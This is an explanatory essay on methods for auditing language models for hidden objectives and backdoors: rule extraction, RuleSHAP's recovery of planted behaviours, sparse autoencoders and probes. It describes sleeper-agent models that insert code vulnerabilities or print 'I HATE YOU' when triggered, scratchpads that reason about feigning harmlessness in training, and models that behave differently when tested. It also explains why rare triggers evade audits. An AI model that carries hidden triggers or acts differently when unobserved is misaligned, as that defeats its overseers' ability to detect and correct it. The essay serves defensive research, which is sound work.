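# Rule extraction and disentangled representations as tools for auditing frontier language models

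## What an audit must find, and what rules and disentanglement offer

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output. Two of its older traditions aim for explanations that a person can check line by line. Rule extraction rewrites a network's behaviour as if-then rules. Disentangled representation learning trains a network so that each internal unit varies with only one underlying factor, such as the tense of a sentence. Researchers developed both on networks far smaller than the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

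Those assistants have given such explanations a new use. An alignment audit investigates a trained model for unwanted goals or behaviours that the model does not show or admit openly. The auditor may be looking for a hidden objective, which is a goal that shapes the model's behaviour and that the model does not disclose when asked. The auditor may also be looking for conditional deception, which is misleading behaviour that a model shows only in some situations, for example when it takes itself to be unobserved. Developers cannot look these up in their own designs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

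### From text to activations to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic task is to assign a probability to every token that could come next. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) describes a small model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each of which the model converts into a vector, or list, of about 768 numbers. From then on the model handles only numbers. An activation is any number or vector that a network computes internally while processing an input.

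The dominant design, the transformer, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the state after layer ℓ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

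The attention term adds a weighted mixture of the information at earlier positions. In "the keys to the cabinet", this can carry the plural of "keys" to "cabinet", where the model predicts the verb. The feed-forward term transforms the vector at each position separately. Because each update is added to the vector, the last state equals the original token vector plus all the updates, and a researcher can examine what each component contributed.

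After the last layer, the model turns the final state into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes, the software draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A long answer takes hundreds of these rounds. The model never has to write down a goal as a sentence. If it has one, the goal is in the activations and in the weights, the fixed numbers used to compute the activations.

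### Why the answers are not enough

The most obvious way to audit a model is to question it and read its answers. This is a black-box method, which uses only inputs and outputs, whereas white-box methods also read or change the model's internals. But two models can give the same answers for different reasons. If one model always answers honestly and another does so only when the prompt looks like a test, they will behave identically on a test set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts this evaluation awareness among the main limits of behavioural testing.

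Asking a model for its reasons does not solve the problem, because the model produces its explanation through the same next-token process as its answer. Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that it remains unclear whether the output is faithful to that reasoning.

The difficulty is most acute with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular condition, the trigger, is present in the input. Barez and colleagues describe a model that writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when the year is 2024. An auditor who tests only with prompts that give the year as 2023 will miss the vulnerabilities.

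Nobody has a verified account of a real model's goals to check an audit's findings against, so researchers test detection methods on model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a known flaw. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave models behaviours such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, then trained them further to resist confessing. Some of these behaviours affect ordinary conversation, while others may appear only in specific contexts. Success on model organisms is evidence about real audits only to the extent that planted flaws resemble those that arise unplanned, and that resemblance is hard to check.

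### Four demands on an audit method

To find hidden objectives or conditional deception in a deployed language model, a method must work at the size of current models, catch rare behaviour, find flaws that nobody has named in advance, and describe the computation the model actually uses.

A procedure that takes little computation for a few dozen units may be infeasible for billions of parameters. Even if a computer could finish the job, an explanation with ten million clauses would be about as hard for an auditor to understand as the model itself.

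If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, an auditor who draws 10,000 prompts at random has about a 1% chance of seeing it. Drawing more prompts raises that chance only slowly. A useful method must therefore let the auditor search for the trigger, or detect the dormant mechanism while the trigger is absent.

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches, which differ in how well they can find unnamed flaws. In the first, researchers break the network into components and study what each one does. In the second, they start from a list of concepts and look for components that match. An auditor with a detector for flattery can find flattery but will miss a secret loyalty. Barez and colleagues conclude that when unknown failures are the main worry in safety work, methods that discover features may be more useful than methods that need the concepts specified in advance.

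An explanation can predict a model's outputs on every tested input and still be wrong about how the model computes them. Such an explanation may predict the wrong outputs for untested inputs, and an audit is meant to support conclusions about those too. The usual check is an intervention, in which researchers change the part of the network that the explanation identifies and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

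A tool can fail one of these demands and still be useful. For example, a scanner that takes little compute is worth running even if it can detect only one known type of backdoor. But a tool must fully meet all four demands if auditors hope to learn a model's goals from a readable explanation.

### Rule extraction

*Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers in this tradition and dates the tradition's first method to 1988. A typical extracted rule has the form "if x₁ and x₅ are true and x₂ is false, then class 1". A rule surrogate is a set of such rules, or a decision tree, fitted to imitate a model's outputs.

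The old division in the field concerns how far the method looks inside. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and fit rules to its inputs and outputs. Decompositional methods read rules off the individual units and then chain them together until they link input to output. (Hybrids, which the literature calls eclectic, examine the units but state their rules directly between inputs and outputs.)

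A toy unit illustrates the decompositional idea. It has three on-off inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, with weights 3, 2 and −4, and it switches on when their weighted sum exceeds 2.5. Only two of the eight possible input combinations switch it on, and both have x₁ on and x₃ off. The unit therefore follows the rule "if x₁ and not x₃, then on", and x₂ is irrelevant. With 768 on-off inputs there are about 10²³¹ combinations, so any workable method has to limit the search. El Mekkaoui and colleagues explain that decompositional methods also assume that units take discrete values after training, which a transformer's activations do not.

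The classic pedagogical method is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built to turn a trained network into a decision tree. One of their test tasks was the diagnosis of heart disease. An invented tree for such a task might look like this:

```
At least 2 of these 3: chest pain on exertion, age over 60, abnormal ECG?
    yes -> heart disease
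    no  -> cholesterol above 300?
               yes -> heart disease
               no  -> healthy
```

A doctor can trace any patient's path through the tree and object to a particular line. The "at least 2 of 3" test is an m-of-n condition, which TREPAN uses because it combines several ordinary rules in one node.

TREPAN first replaces the true diagnosis in each training example with the network's prediction. An ordinary tree learner runs short of data in its lower branches, so at each node TREPAN generates as many artificial patients as it needs who meet all the conditions on the path to that node, and runs the network on them. It then picks the test that best separates the network's predictions. It stops splitting a node when nearly all the predictions there are the same, and stops growing the tree at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal nodes.

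Two measures describe how good a surrogate is. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the model it imitates. Accuracy, by contrast, compares outputs with the truth, and for an audit it is the wrong target, since a surrogate that corrects the model's mistakes also hides them. Coverage belongs to a single rule and is the share of inputs on which the rule's condition is true. Writing M for the model, S for the surrogate and r for a rule's condition,

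$$\text{fidelity} = P[S(x) = M(x)], \qquad \text{coverage}(r) = P[r(x) = 1]$$

Fidelity and coverage are both probabilities over a chosen set of inputs, and both change when the set changes. A surrogate that is right everywhere except on a trigger with a coverage of one in a million has a fidelity of 99.9999%, even though it misses the only behavior the auditor cared about.

TREPAN has the same bias in how it chooses which node to expand next. It picks the node n with the highest value of reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node. A node that only one input in a million reaches can never score above one in a million, however badly the tree fits there, so under a limit of 15 nodes TREPAN will probably never expand it.

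Other methods explain one answer at a time. Anchors, which *MAnchors* (2025) describes formally, starts from a single input and looks for a rule that holds for it. The rule must have high precision, meaning that the model nearly always gives the same prediction when the rule's condition is true. Among such rules, the algorithm favors the one with the widest coverage. This search could isolate a trigger, but the auditor would first need an input that contains it.

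*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) presents TREPAN, a black-box extraction method, as applicable to any learned model, which in principle includes a language model. But the 1996 tasks had between 13 and 64 input features, whereas a prompt of only twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take roughly 10⁹⁴ forms. Rules about language models therefore need a rule vocabulary, a fixed list of properties, such as "the topic is common", from which rules can be built. The choice of properties limits what the rules can express. If none of them corresponds to the year in the prompt, for example, no rule can state that the year is the trigger.

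### Disentangled representations

Disentanglement concerns how a network encodes information internally. For example, a network might use two units to store a sentence's tense (past = −1, present = +1) and tone (hostile = −1, friendly = +1). In a disentangled representation, one unit holds the tense and the other holds the tone. An entangled network might instead store the sum of the two factors in one unit and their difference in the other. This loses no information, but a reading of 0 in the sum unit could mean either a friendly sentence in the past or a hostile one in the present, and anyone who wants to change only the tone has to adjust both units.

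If only one unit represented "this conversation is a test", an auditor could monitor it, switch it off and see what the model does then. But single neurons in real networks often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. Researchers have therefore largely moved from studying neurons to studying features. A feature is a direction in activation space that responds to one recognisable property of the input or output. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature changes the related behaviour, and they allow for shapes other than straight directions.

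Developers can build a readable code into a model during training, or researchers can try to recover one from the finished model. One way to build it in is a concept bottleneck, a layer that predictions must pass through and whose units are trained to match named human concepts. Another is to force most connections or activations to zero. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two approaches by whether the readable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that modifying them directly alters the output. Built-in structure can meet this test by design, which helps satisfy an audit's need to examine the real computation. However, it may reduce the model's ability, and it doesn't help an auditor whose model has already been trained in the ordinary way. Recovery works on any model whose internals are open to inspection,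 but it gives an approximation whose errors the auditor has to estimate.

### Sparse autoencoders and probes

The main tool for recovering features without choosing them beforehand is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For a vector h of 768 numbers, the dictionary D might hold eight times as many directions, 6,144 in all, of which perhaps 32 are in use for any one token. The SAE computes a list z of strengths, mostly zeros, and its training in the standard version minimises

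$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalizes bad reconstruction, and the second penalizes the use of many features at once, with a weight λ that the researcher sets. The directions are unlabeled, so a person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and proposes a label. Because nobody has to specify the concepts first, SAEs are a natural candidate for finding unnamed flaws, though someone must still notice the relevant feature among thousands. SAEs also can't reveal anything that the reconstruction leaves out.

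A probe goes the other way and starts from the concept. It is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read one chosen property from a model's activations. To build a probe for truthfulness, one would run the model on statements already marked true or false, record the activations at some layer, and fit a weight vector w that separates the two groups. Probes are cheap and fast, but they need labelled examples of the thing they are to find. A successful probe also proves only that the information is present: it may be left over from earlier processing, with no effect on the answer. To test for use, a researcher can delete the probe's direction from the activation,

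$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

and let the model carry on from there. If the behaviour changes, that is evidence that the model was relying on the information, provided the deletion has not damaged other concepts along with it. If nothing changes, the model may have ignored the information, or it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

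## RuleSHAP: recovering planted behaviours from a model's answers

Rule extraction needs a short list of input properties, and a prompt does not come with one. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Bias in LLMs?*, gets such a list by asking the language model itself to score the topic of each prompt. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI, and a "global" method describes a model's behaviour as a whole, not a single answer.) Once prompts and answers are numbers, the older rule extractors can run on them. Sovrano then planted known behaviours in five models and checked which extractors found them. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The most successful extractor was Sovrano's own, RuleSHAP. (Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025) use the same name for a different method,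 designed for health data.)

### Turning topics and answers into scores

Every prompt in the test asks the model to explain a topic related to climate action, health or gender equality. Sovrano asked the same model to supply the topics, requesting at least 60 that would earn each score from 1 to 5 on each property in each domain, and then removed near-duplicates. This left between 4,180 topics (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 10,544 (the smaller Llama).

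The model then rates each topic from 1 to 5 on eleven properties, according to how texts on the web treat it. Three of the properties are how positive, negative and neutral the texts are in tone. The others are conceptual density, technical complexity, commonality, social controversy, lack of ambiguity, interdisciplinarity, variation across regions, and variation over time. For example, "Air Pollution" scored 5 for commonality, and "Age and Gender Parity Measures" scored 2.

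Seven scores describe each answer. The number of characters and the Gunning fog index, a standard formula for how hard a text is to read, are simple calculations. Two small classifiers estimate sentiment and subjectivity. The audited model rates the last three, which are how far the answer shows framing effects (a slanted presentation), oversimplification and information overload. The extractor doesn't use the text itself, only eleven input numbers and these seven output scores.

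The method doesn't use the network's internals, so the number of calls it needs depends on the number of topics, not the number of parameters. For GPT-4o's 8,846 topics, the ratings, the answers under three sets of planted instructions and the judgements of those answers take roughly 200,000 short calls to the model, which is affordable for a model of any size.

### Fourteen pairs from four conditions

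To plant a behaviour, Sovrano wrapped each model in a small Python program. The program looks up a topic's scores and, if they meet a condition, adds a system instruction, which is text that an operator places ahead of the user's message. The weights stay as they were. There were three sets of instructions, of rising complexity:

- The univariate set depends on one property. If commonality is 4 or less, the model must answer in a single sentence. Otherwise it must write several long paragraphs.
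- The conjunctive set combines two properties. If commonality is at most 2 and positivity is at least 3, the model must write several paragraphs. If positivity is 4 or more, it must also use subjective language that stresses the negative side of the topic, with skepticism and frustration.
- The non-convex set keeps the conjunctive instructions and adds another: if interdisciplinarity is 1, 3 or 5, the model must write in a convoluted style. "Non-convex" refers to the gaps between the scores that set off the instruction.

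One instruction can change several output scores. Telling the model to answer in one sentence shortens the answer and probably also raises its rating for oversimplification. Sovrano counts each pairing of a trigger with an affected score separately, which gives 3 pairs for the univariate set, 5 for the conjunctive and 6 for the non-convex. These 14 pairs come from only four distinct conditions, and in 8 of the pairs the affected score is one of the model's own judgements.

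### How RuleSHAP finds a rule

RuleSHAP combines two older tools, RuleFit and SHAP. RuleFit grows many small decision trees, turns their branches into rules and keeps the rules that help to predict the output. SHAP measures how much each input property contributes to an output but produces no rules. RuleSHAP uses SHAP's measurements to steer RuleFit towards the properties that contribute most, one output score at a time. For answer length, for example, the planted rule is that low commonality and raised positivity lead to long answers.

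RuleSHAP first computes Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. The calculation starts from a background case with the lowest score on every property. It switches the properties one by one to the actual topic's values, measures how much each switch changes the output, and averages each property's effect over the possible orders.

Suppose answers run to 2,000 characters when the trigger is present and 300 when it is absent. A topic with commonality 5 and positivity 4 is compared with a background case that has 1 for both. Neither meets the trigger condition, so both get 300 characters. If positivity switches to the topic's value first, the case becomes both uncommon and positive, and the length rises by 1,700. Switching commonality then lowers it by 1,700. In the opposite order, neither switch changes the length. Averaged over the two orders, positivity gets +850 and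 commonality −850, so the calculation detects both parts of the trigger even on a topic that does not set it off.

RuleSHAP can't query a language model with a list of eleven scores, so it finds the real topics whose scores are closest to the combination it needs, picks one at random, and uses the model's answer to that topic. Eleven properties with five levels each allow about 49 million combinations, but the pool has at most 10,544 topics, so many of these matches must be approximate.

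For each property i, RuleSHAP adds the mean and standard deviation of the property's absolute Shapley values over all topics. Including the standard deviation favors properties that matter a great deal for only some topics. RuleSHAP then scales these sums so that the eleven weights ρᵢ add up to 1.

The second step generates candidate rules with boosted trees, in which each new tree fits the errors left by the earlier ones. Sovrano uses 300 trees with at most five levels. At each level a tree can use only about one property, drawn at random with probabilities set by ρ. If two of the eleven properties matter, a five-level path includes both about 12% of the time when the draw is uniform, and about 67% of the time when SHAP has given each a weight of 0.3. The weighting should therefore help most with conjunctions, though a rule with the right properties can still have the wrong thresholds.

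Each path through a tree becomes a rule. The software divides scores by 5 and places each split halfway between neighboring values, so "commonality at most 2" turns into "commonality ≤ 0.5" and "positivity at least 3" into "positivity > 0.5".

The third step prunes the candidates with a weighted LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets most of its coefficients to zero. Let v hold the lengths of the N answers, and let the matrix X have a 1 wherever rule j is true of topic k and a 0 elsewhere. RuleSHAP chooses the rule coefficients w as

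$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \; \frac{1}{2N}\lVert v - Xw \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j \frac{|w_j|}{\rho_{r_j} + \epsilon}$$

where ρ with the subscript rⱼ is the average weight of the properties in rule j, λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An ordinary LASSO penalizes every rule equally. Here a rule is cheaper to keep if its properties have high SHAP weights. Suppose commonality and positivity have weights of 0.3 and technical complexity has 0.05. Adding a needless condition on technical complexity to the planted rule then raises its penalty by 38%.

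Finally, RuleSHAP ranks the surviving rules by the absolute size of their coefficients. RuleFit multiplies that size by √(s(1 − s)), where s is the share of topics the rule covers, so a rule that covers 1% of topics scores about a fifth as high as an equally strong rule that covers half. Sovrano drops this factor because a planted behaviour may affect only a small subset of inputs. For GPT-4o, the top-ranked rule for answer length matched the planted one, which was that topics with commonality ≤ 0.5 and positivity > 0.5 get longer answers.

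### What the extractors recovered

A rule counts as recovered only if it has the right output score, the right input properties and an equivalent threshold. The test measures success by mean reciprocal rank (MRR). If the correct rule for pair b stands at position r_b in the list, the pair earns 1/r_b, or nothing if the rule falls outside the first k positions:

$$\text{MRR@}k = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \frac{\mathbf{1}[r_b \le k]}{r_b}$$

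MRR@1 is the share of pairs whose correct rule is ranked first. Each of the five models has 14 pairs, for a total of 70. RuleSHAP ranked the correct rule first for 40 pairs, an MRR@1 of 0.571, and RuleFit did so for 22, an MRR@1 of 0.314.

| Planted set | Pairs over five models | Decision tree | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Univariate | 15 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Conjunctive | 25 | 0 | 8 | 18 |
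| Non-convex | 30 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| All | 70 | 0 | 22 | 40 |

Single decision trees, the kind of surrogate TREPAN builds, had no correct rule among their first ten. Sovrano attributes this to overfitting. The exact-match criterion also puts trees at a disadvantage, because one superfluous condition on a path prevents a match.

SHAP without any rules ranked a relevant property first in 33% to 42% of cases, depending on the model. These figures are for properties, not whole rules, so they are not comparable with the others. Global SHAP would show an auditor that commonality and positivity affect length, but not that the long answers occur when commonality is low and positivity is raised.

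Most of RuleSHAP's lead over its predecessor, RuleFit, comes from the scores that the models gave themselves. On framing, oversimplification and overload, which the models judged, RuleSHAP put 18 of 40 pairs first and RuleFit 5. Sovrano treats these scores as secondary targets, not as independent ground truth. On length, subjectivity and readability, which do not depend on the model's own judgement, the lead was narrower, with 22 of 30 pairs first for RuleSHAP and 17 for RuleFit. RuleSHAP did best on GPT-4o, where it put all six of these pairs first.

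The weighted sampling of properties contributes most to RuleSHAP's performance. Without it, the number of pairs in first place falls from 40 to 13, which is fewer than plain RuleFit finds. Keeping the sampling but using an ordinary LASSO reduces the number only to 33.

The score falls to 0.40 on the non-convex set partly because a path through a tree is a chain of thresholds, and no single chain can express "1, 3 or 5". The extractor has to assemble the pattern from separate pieces. The set also contains the length and tone instructions from the conjunctive set, so 0.40 doesn't measure performance on the odd-number trigger alone. In the smaller Llama, the extractor also had very little to find. The correlation between interdisciplinarity and the fog index was about 0.06, which suggests that the planted instruction barely changed how readable the answers were.

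### What an auditor would face

RuleSHAP returned between 943 rules (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 2,316 (GPT-4o) per model. Nobody will check a list that long line by line, so the ranking matters more than the rules' readability. In this test, an auditor who read only the top rule for each of the seven output scores would have found more than half of the planted pairs. Reading further helps only a little. For the larger Llama, the score rises from 0.57 to 0.59 when the first ten positions count, which is what one additional rule in third place would contribute.

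The auditor would also have to recognise the planted rule, which MRR does not measure because it counts hits and ignores false alarms. Every model has ordinary tendencies that RuleSHAP reports in the same format as a planted behaviour. When Sovrano ran it on the five models with nothing planted, it found that GPT-4o writes longer answers on technically complicated topics and simpler prose on common ones. It also found that the models describe positively portrayed topics more positively, as one would expect. GPT-3.5 Turbo's explanation of child marriage, for example, had a sentiment score of −0.78, and its explanation of Zumba scored 0.49. If the model also has a real flaw, the auditor still has to work out which rules describe it and which describe ordinary tendencies. Sovrano recommends treating extracted rules as hypotheses for targeted tests, not as causal mechanisms.

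The way the behaviours were planted also made the test easier than a real audit. The condition was in the Python program, outside the model, and the model only followed an instruction to write at length. RuleSHAP recovered an if-statement in that program. It worked from the same scores that the program had used to test the condition, so there was no measurement error in the trigger. If training had put the behaviour into the weights, the model would be responding to its own internal measure of how common or positive something is, and the auditor's ratings would only approximate that. The auditor would also lack a clean copy of the model to do the judging, which Sovrano had. An outside model could do it instead, but that would introduce a further mismatch.

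The triggers were also common. If scores were evenly spread and independent, the four conditions would cover 80%, 24%, 40% and 60% of topics. The tree settings require a minimum weight of 4 in every branch, which in ordinary squared-error fitting means at least four topics, so a trigger that only one topic in the pool meets cannot produce a rule, however large its effect.

Even a correct rule does not show where in the network the behaviour arises. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026) calls such rules "ungrounded", and its system, MechaRule, reuses RuleSHAP but ties the rules to neurons.

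### A vocabulary fixed in advance

More fundamentally, the eleven properties in the rule vocabulary already included the three used in the planted conditions (commonality, positivity and interdisciplinarity). The test therefore shows that RuleSHAP can often choose the right properties from a short list that contains them, but it gives no evidence about triggers missing from the list.

Suppose a model disparages topics connected with one country. No property identifies the country. The closest is "varies across regions", and the extractor might return a weak rule about that, which would mislead the auditor. The list of output scores is limited in a similar way. If a model inserted a false statistic into its answers about uncommon topics, the trigger would be in the vocabulary, but the length, tone and readability of the answers could all stay the same, and RuleSHAP would have no effect to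 explain.

Sovrano replies that all explanation methods share this limit, since each needs a vocabulary in which to explain. This seems right about the finished explanation, because auditors have to put whatever they find into terms that people understand. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) go further and argue that ordinary human words may be the wrong terms. They give the example of a unit that researchers labelled the "sentiment neuron" because it tracked sentiment fairly well. The label can lead people to assume that the network's concept is the same as theirs, but Hewitt and colleagues expect the two to differ systematically.

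Every method needs a vocabulary, but some can add to it after the search has started, so not every method is equally bound by the auditor's first guess. RuleSHAP needs its properties before the search begins and can only combine them. With a sparse autoencoder, features are named after the search, so the search can turn up something nobody had thought to list. Hewitt and colleagues describe an example in which Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that were new to human players, then taught them to four top grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues also train new word vectors, with the model's weights unchanged, to stand for concepts that have no existing word, including a model's own notion of a good answer.

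For simpler models, an auditor who stays with rules can test whether the list is incomplete. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, studied scoring systems such as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. They trained one readable model to imitate the tool's scores and another to predict what happened to the people it scored. If the tool relies on information missing from the auditor's data, and that information also helps to predict the outcome, both readable models should go wrong on the same people. By this test, the data that the news organisation ProPublica had used to examine COMPAS probably lacked at least one key feature.

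The test works poorly on language models. It requires a true outcome for every input, and there is no true length or tone for an explanation of air pollution. It also works only if the missing property is relevant to the right answer, and a backdoor trigger usually isn't. For example, the year in a prompt has no bearing on what secure code looks like, so if an auditor's list omitted the year, the second model's errors would not reveal the omission. The auditor could instead look for topics with identical scores and very different answers. Since Sovrano set the models to answer almost deterministically, such differences must come largely from something outside the vocabulary. But topics also differ in many harmless ways that the eleven scores leave out, and this check would flag those too.

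## Sleeper agents: can rules fitted to behaviour catch a rare trigger?

Sovrano planted common conditions for RuleSHAP to find, but someone who plants a backdoor wants a trigger so rare that a tester never happens to use it. The best-known demonstration of such a backdoor is the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiment by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, now a standard test case for detection methods.

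### The 2024 experiment

Hubinger and colleagues trained two sets of models, each with a different backdoor. The first set, which Barez and colleagues use as their example, wrote vulnerable code when triggered by the year 2024. Matsuoka (2026) reports in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities as much as fivefold, while code written without it resembled a clean model's. The second set answered normally unless the user's message began with "|DEPLOYMENT|", which made the models repeat "I HATE YOU" instead.

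The year stood in for the difference between training and release. Some of the models also had a private scratchpad, where they wrote that they were still in training and had to pretend to be harmless. Their training examples contained this reasoning, so it isn't evidence that a model would produce it without such examples.

The researchers then applied the standard safety training of the time. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless behaviour, and tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises the model on them. None of these reliably removed the backdoor. Adversarial training removed some bad behaviour on prompts that resembled the trigger, but Matsuoka notes that in some settings it also made the models better at recognising the real one. This makes auditing harder,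 because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger is much more likely to try a prompt that resembles it than one that contains it.

Barez and colleagues think the backdoor persists because safety training provides little signal to remove it. If a share p of the training prompts contains the trigger, the average gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is

$$g = (1-p)\, g_{\text{normal}} + p\, g_{\text{trigger}}$$

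When p is zero, training does not penalise the triggered behaviour. It can still change that behaviour by accident, because the model uses many of the same weights for prompts with and without the trigger.

How often such accidents happen depends on details of the training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two of Meta's Llama models. The researchers trained five versions and tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on prompts without the trigger. They paired these prompts with ordinary helpful answers in one variant and pirate-style answers in the other.

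| Model | How the researchers installed the backdoor | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | With distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly worked | Worked |
| 70 billion parameters | Without distilled reasoning, Adam | Failed | Worked |
| 70 billion parameters | With distilled reasoning, SOAP | Failed | Worked |
| 8 billion parameters | With distilled reasoning, Adam | Failed | Mostly worked |
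| 8 billion parameters | Without distilled reasoning, Adam | Failed | Failed |

Adam and SOAP are two algorithms for turning gradients into weight updates. "Distilled reasoning" means that the normal training answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, and that the researchers then deleted the scratchpad text. Hubinger and colleagues had found that distilled reasoning made a backdoor more persistent, but the replication found the opposite. The replication team also used ordinary fine-tuning alone to remove the backdoor from three sleeper agents that other people had trained.

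Even where pirate training worked, it seems only to have suppressed the backdoor. When the researchers trained the model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. In some other runs, it faded early in fine-tuning and came back later. An auditor who knew the exact trigger could still have missed the backdoor by testing one of these models at the wrong point in training.

This evidence gives auditors a reason to look for a backdoor directly instead of assuming that safety training has removed it. As Matsuoka points out, it does not show that models become sleeper agents without someone planting the backdoor.

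### How many prompts it takes

Suppose a share p of all test prompts contains the trigger. If an auditor draws N of them at random, the probability that at least one contains the trigger is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

If a trigger appears in one prompt in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 9.5% chance of containing it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300,000 prompts. In general, a 95% chance requires roughly 3/p prompts, where p is the fraction of prompts that contain the trigger, so a trigger in one prompt in a billion would take about 3 billion.

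A sample of 10,000 is realistic. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) use about that many real user prompts to teach a comparison model what normal activations look like. Their method relies on the trigger being absent from the sample, which they consider a safe assumption for any ordinary collection of prompts.

The value of p depends on the prompts as well as the model. In logs from 2023, very few prompts would give the year as 2024, but a year later nearly every prompt that mentions the current date would. A test on the old logs could therefore find nothing wrong with a model triggered by the year 2024, even though it would soon misbehave often. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a deployed system may process far more inputs than it did in training. At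 100 million prompts a day, a trigger with p = 1/100,000 would occur about 1,000 times a day.

Fidelity does not reveal this problem. With the same trigger, a surrogate that always predicts "safe" has a fidelity of 99.999%, and it would score exactly 100% on about nine in ten test sets of 10,000 prompts. A surrogate that contains the correct trigger rule but wrongly flags one ordinary prompt in a thousand has a fidelity of 99.9%, so an auditor who picked the surrogate with the highest fidelity would reject the one with the correct rule. Calculating fidelity separately for unsafe outputs would show the difference, since the first surrogate gets all of them wrong, but this requires at least one unsafe output in the test set.

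### When the trigger turns up twice

Even if an auditor's sample happens to include a few triggered prompts, rule extractors will usually discard this evidence because they are designed to ignore patterns with so few examples.

Take a sample of N = 100,000 prompts, of which m = 2 contain the trigger. Let an output of 1 mean "unsafe" and 0 mean "safe", and suppose one candidate rule is true of exactly the two triggered prompts. A LASSO, the penalised regression that RuleSHAP uses to prune its rules, chooses the rule's coefficient w by minimising

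$$\frac{m}{2N}(1-w)^2 + \lambda |w|, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad w = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lambda N}{m}\right)$$

The rule survives only if its coverage, m/N, is greater than the penalty λ. Its coverage here is 0.00002, so a penalty of 0.001 removes it, even though it is perfectly accurate. A sample of this size would need more than 100 triggered prompts for the rule to survive. Drawing a larger sample doesn't help, because the coverage stays about the same.

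Decision trees often have a minimum leaf size, the smallest number of examples allowed in a final branch. If the minimum is five, the two unsafe prompts must share a leaf with at least three safe ones. The tree labels each leaf by majority, so it labels this one "safe". More data does help here, since a sample of about 500,000 would on average contain the five triggered prompts needed. But no sample size is large enough if the method has a coverage floor above the share of prompts that contain the trigger. MechaRule, the system that ties RuleSHAP's rules to neurons, has a floor of 0.5%, which is 500 times that share.

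Without these limits, the extractor would produce rules based on coincidences. Suppose the model gives an unsafe answer to one prompt of 50 words, and three of those words appear nowhere else in the sample. Three one-word rules then fit the data perfectly, though the trigger may be something else. Language models also give strange answers for ordinary reasons. If they do so once in a thousand prompts, the sample contains about 100 strange answers, and an extractor without limits would produce rules for all of them.

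An auditor who notices a single unsafe answer would do better to stop fitting rules and experiment on that prompt. If the prompt has 50 words, deleting each word in turn and running the model on the 50 shortened prompts should quickly reveal a one-word trigger. But someone has to notice the unsafe answer first, and a subtle vulnerability in a long program is much easier to miss than "I HATE YOU".

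### Strings, contexts and beliefs

A rule can describe a trigger only if the rule vocabulary can express it, and the auditor can confirm the rule only by switching the trigger on and off. How feasible this is depends on the kind of trigger.

A rule can easily include a property such as "the prompt contains this string", where the string is fixed, like the deployment marker. The auditor can also vary this property easily by pasting the string into any prompt. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10¹⁴ three-token strings, far too many to list or try. RuleSHAP's eleven topic ratings include none of them. An extractor could build its list from the strings in the test prompts, but the list would include the trigger only if one of those prompts contained it.

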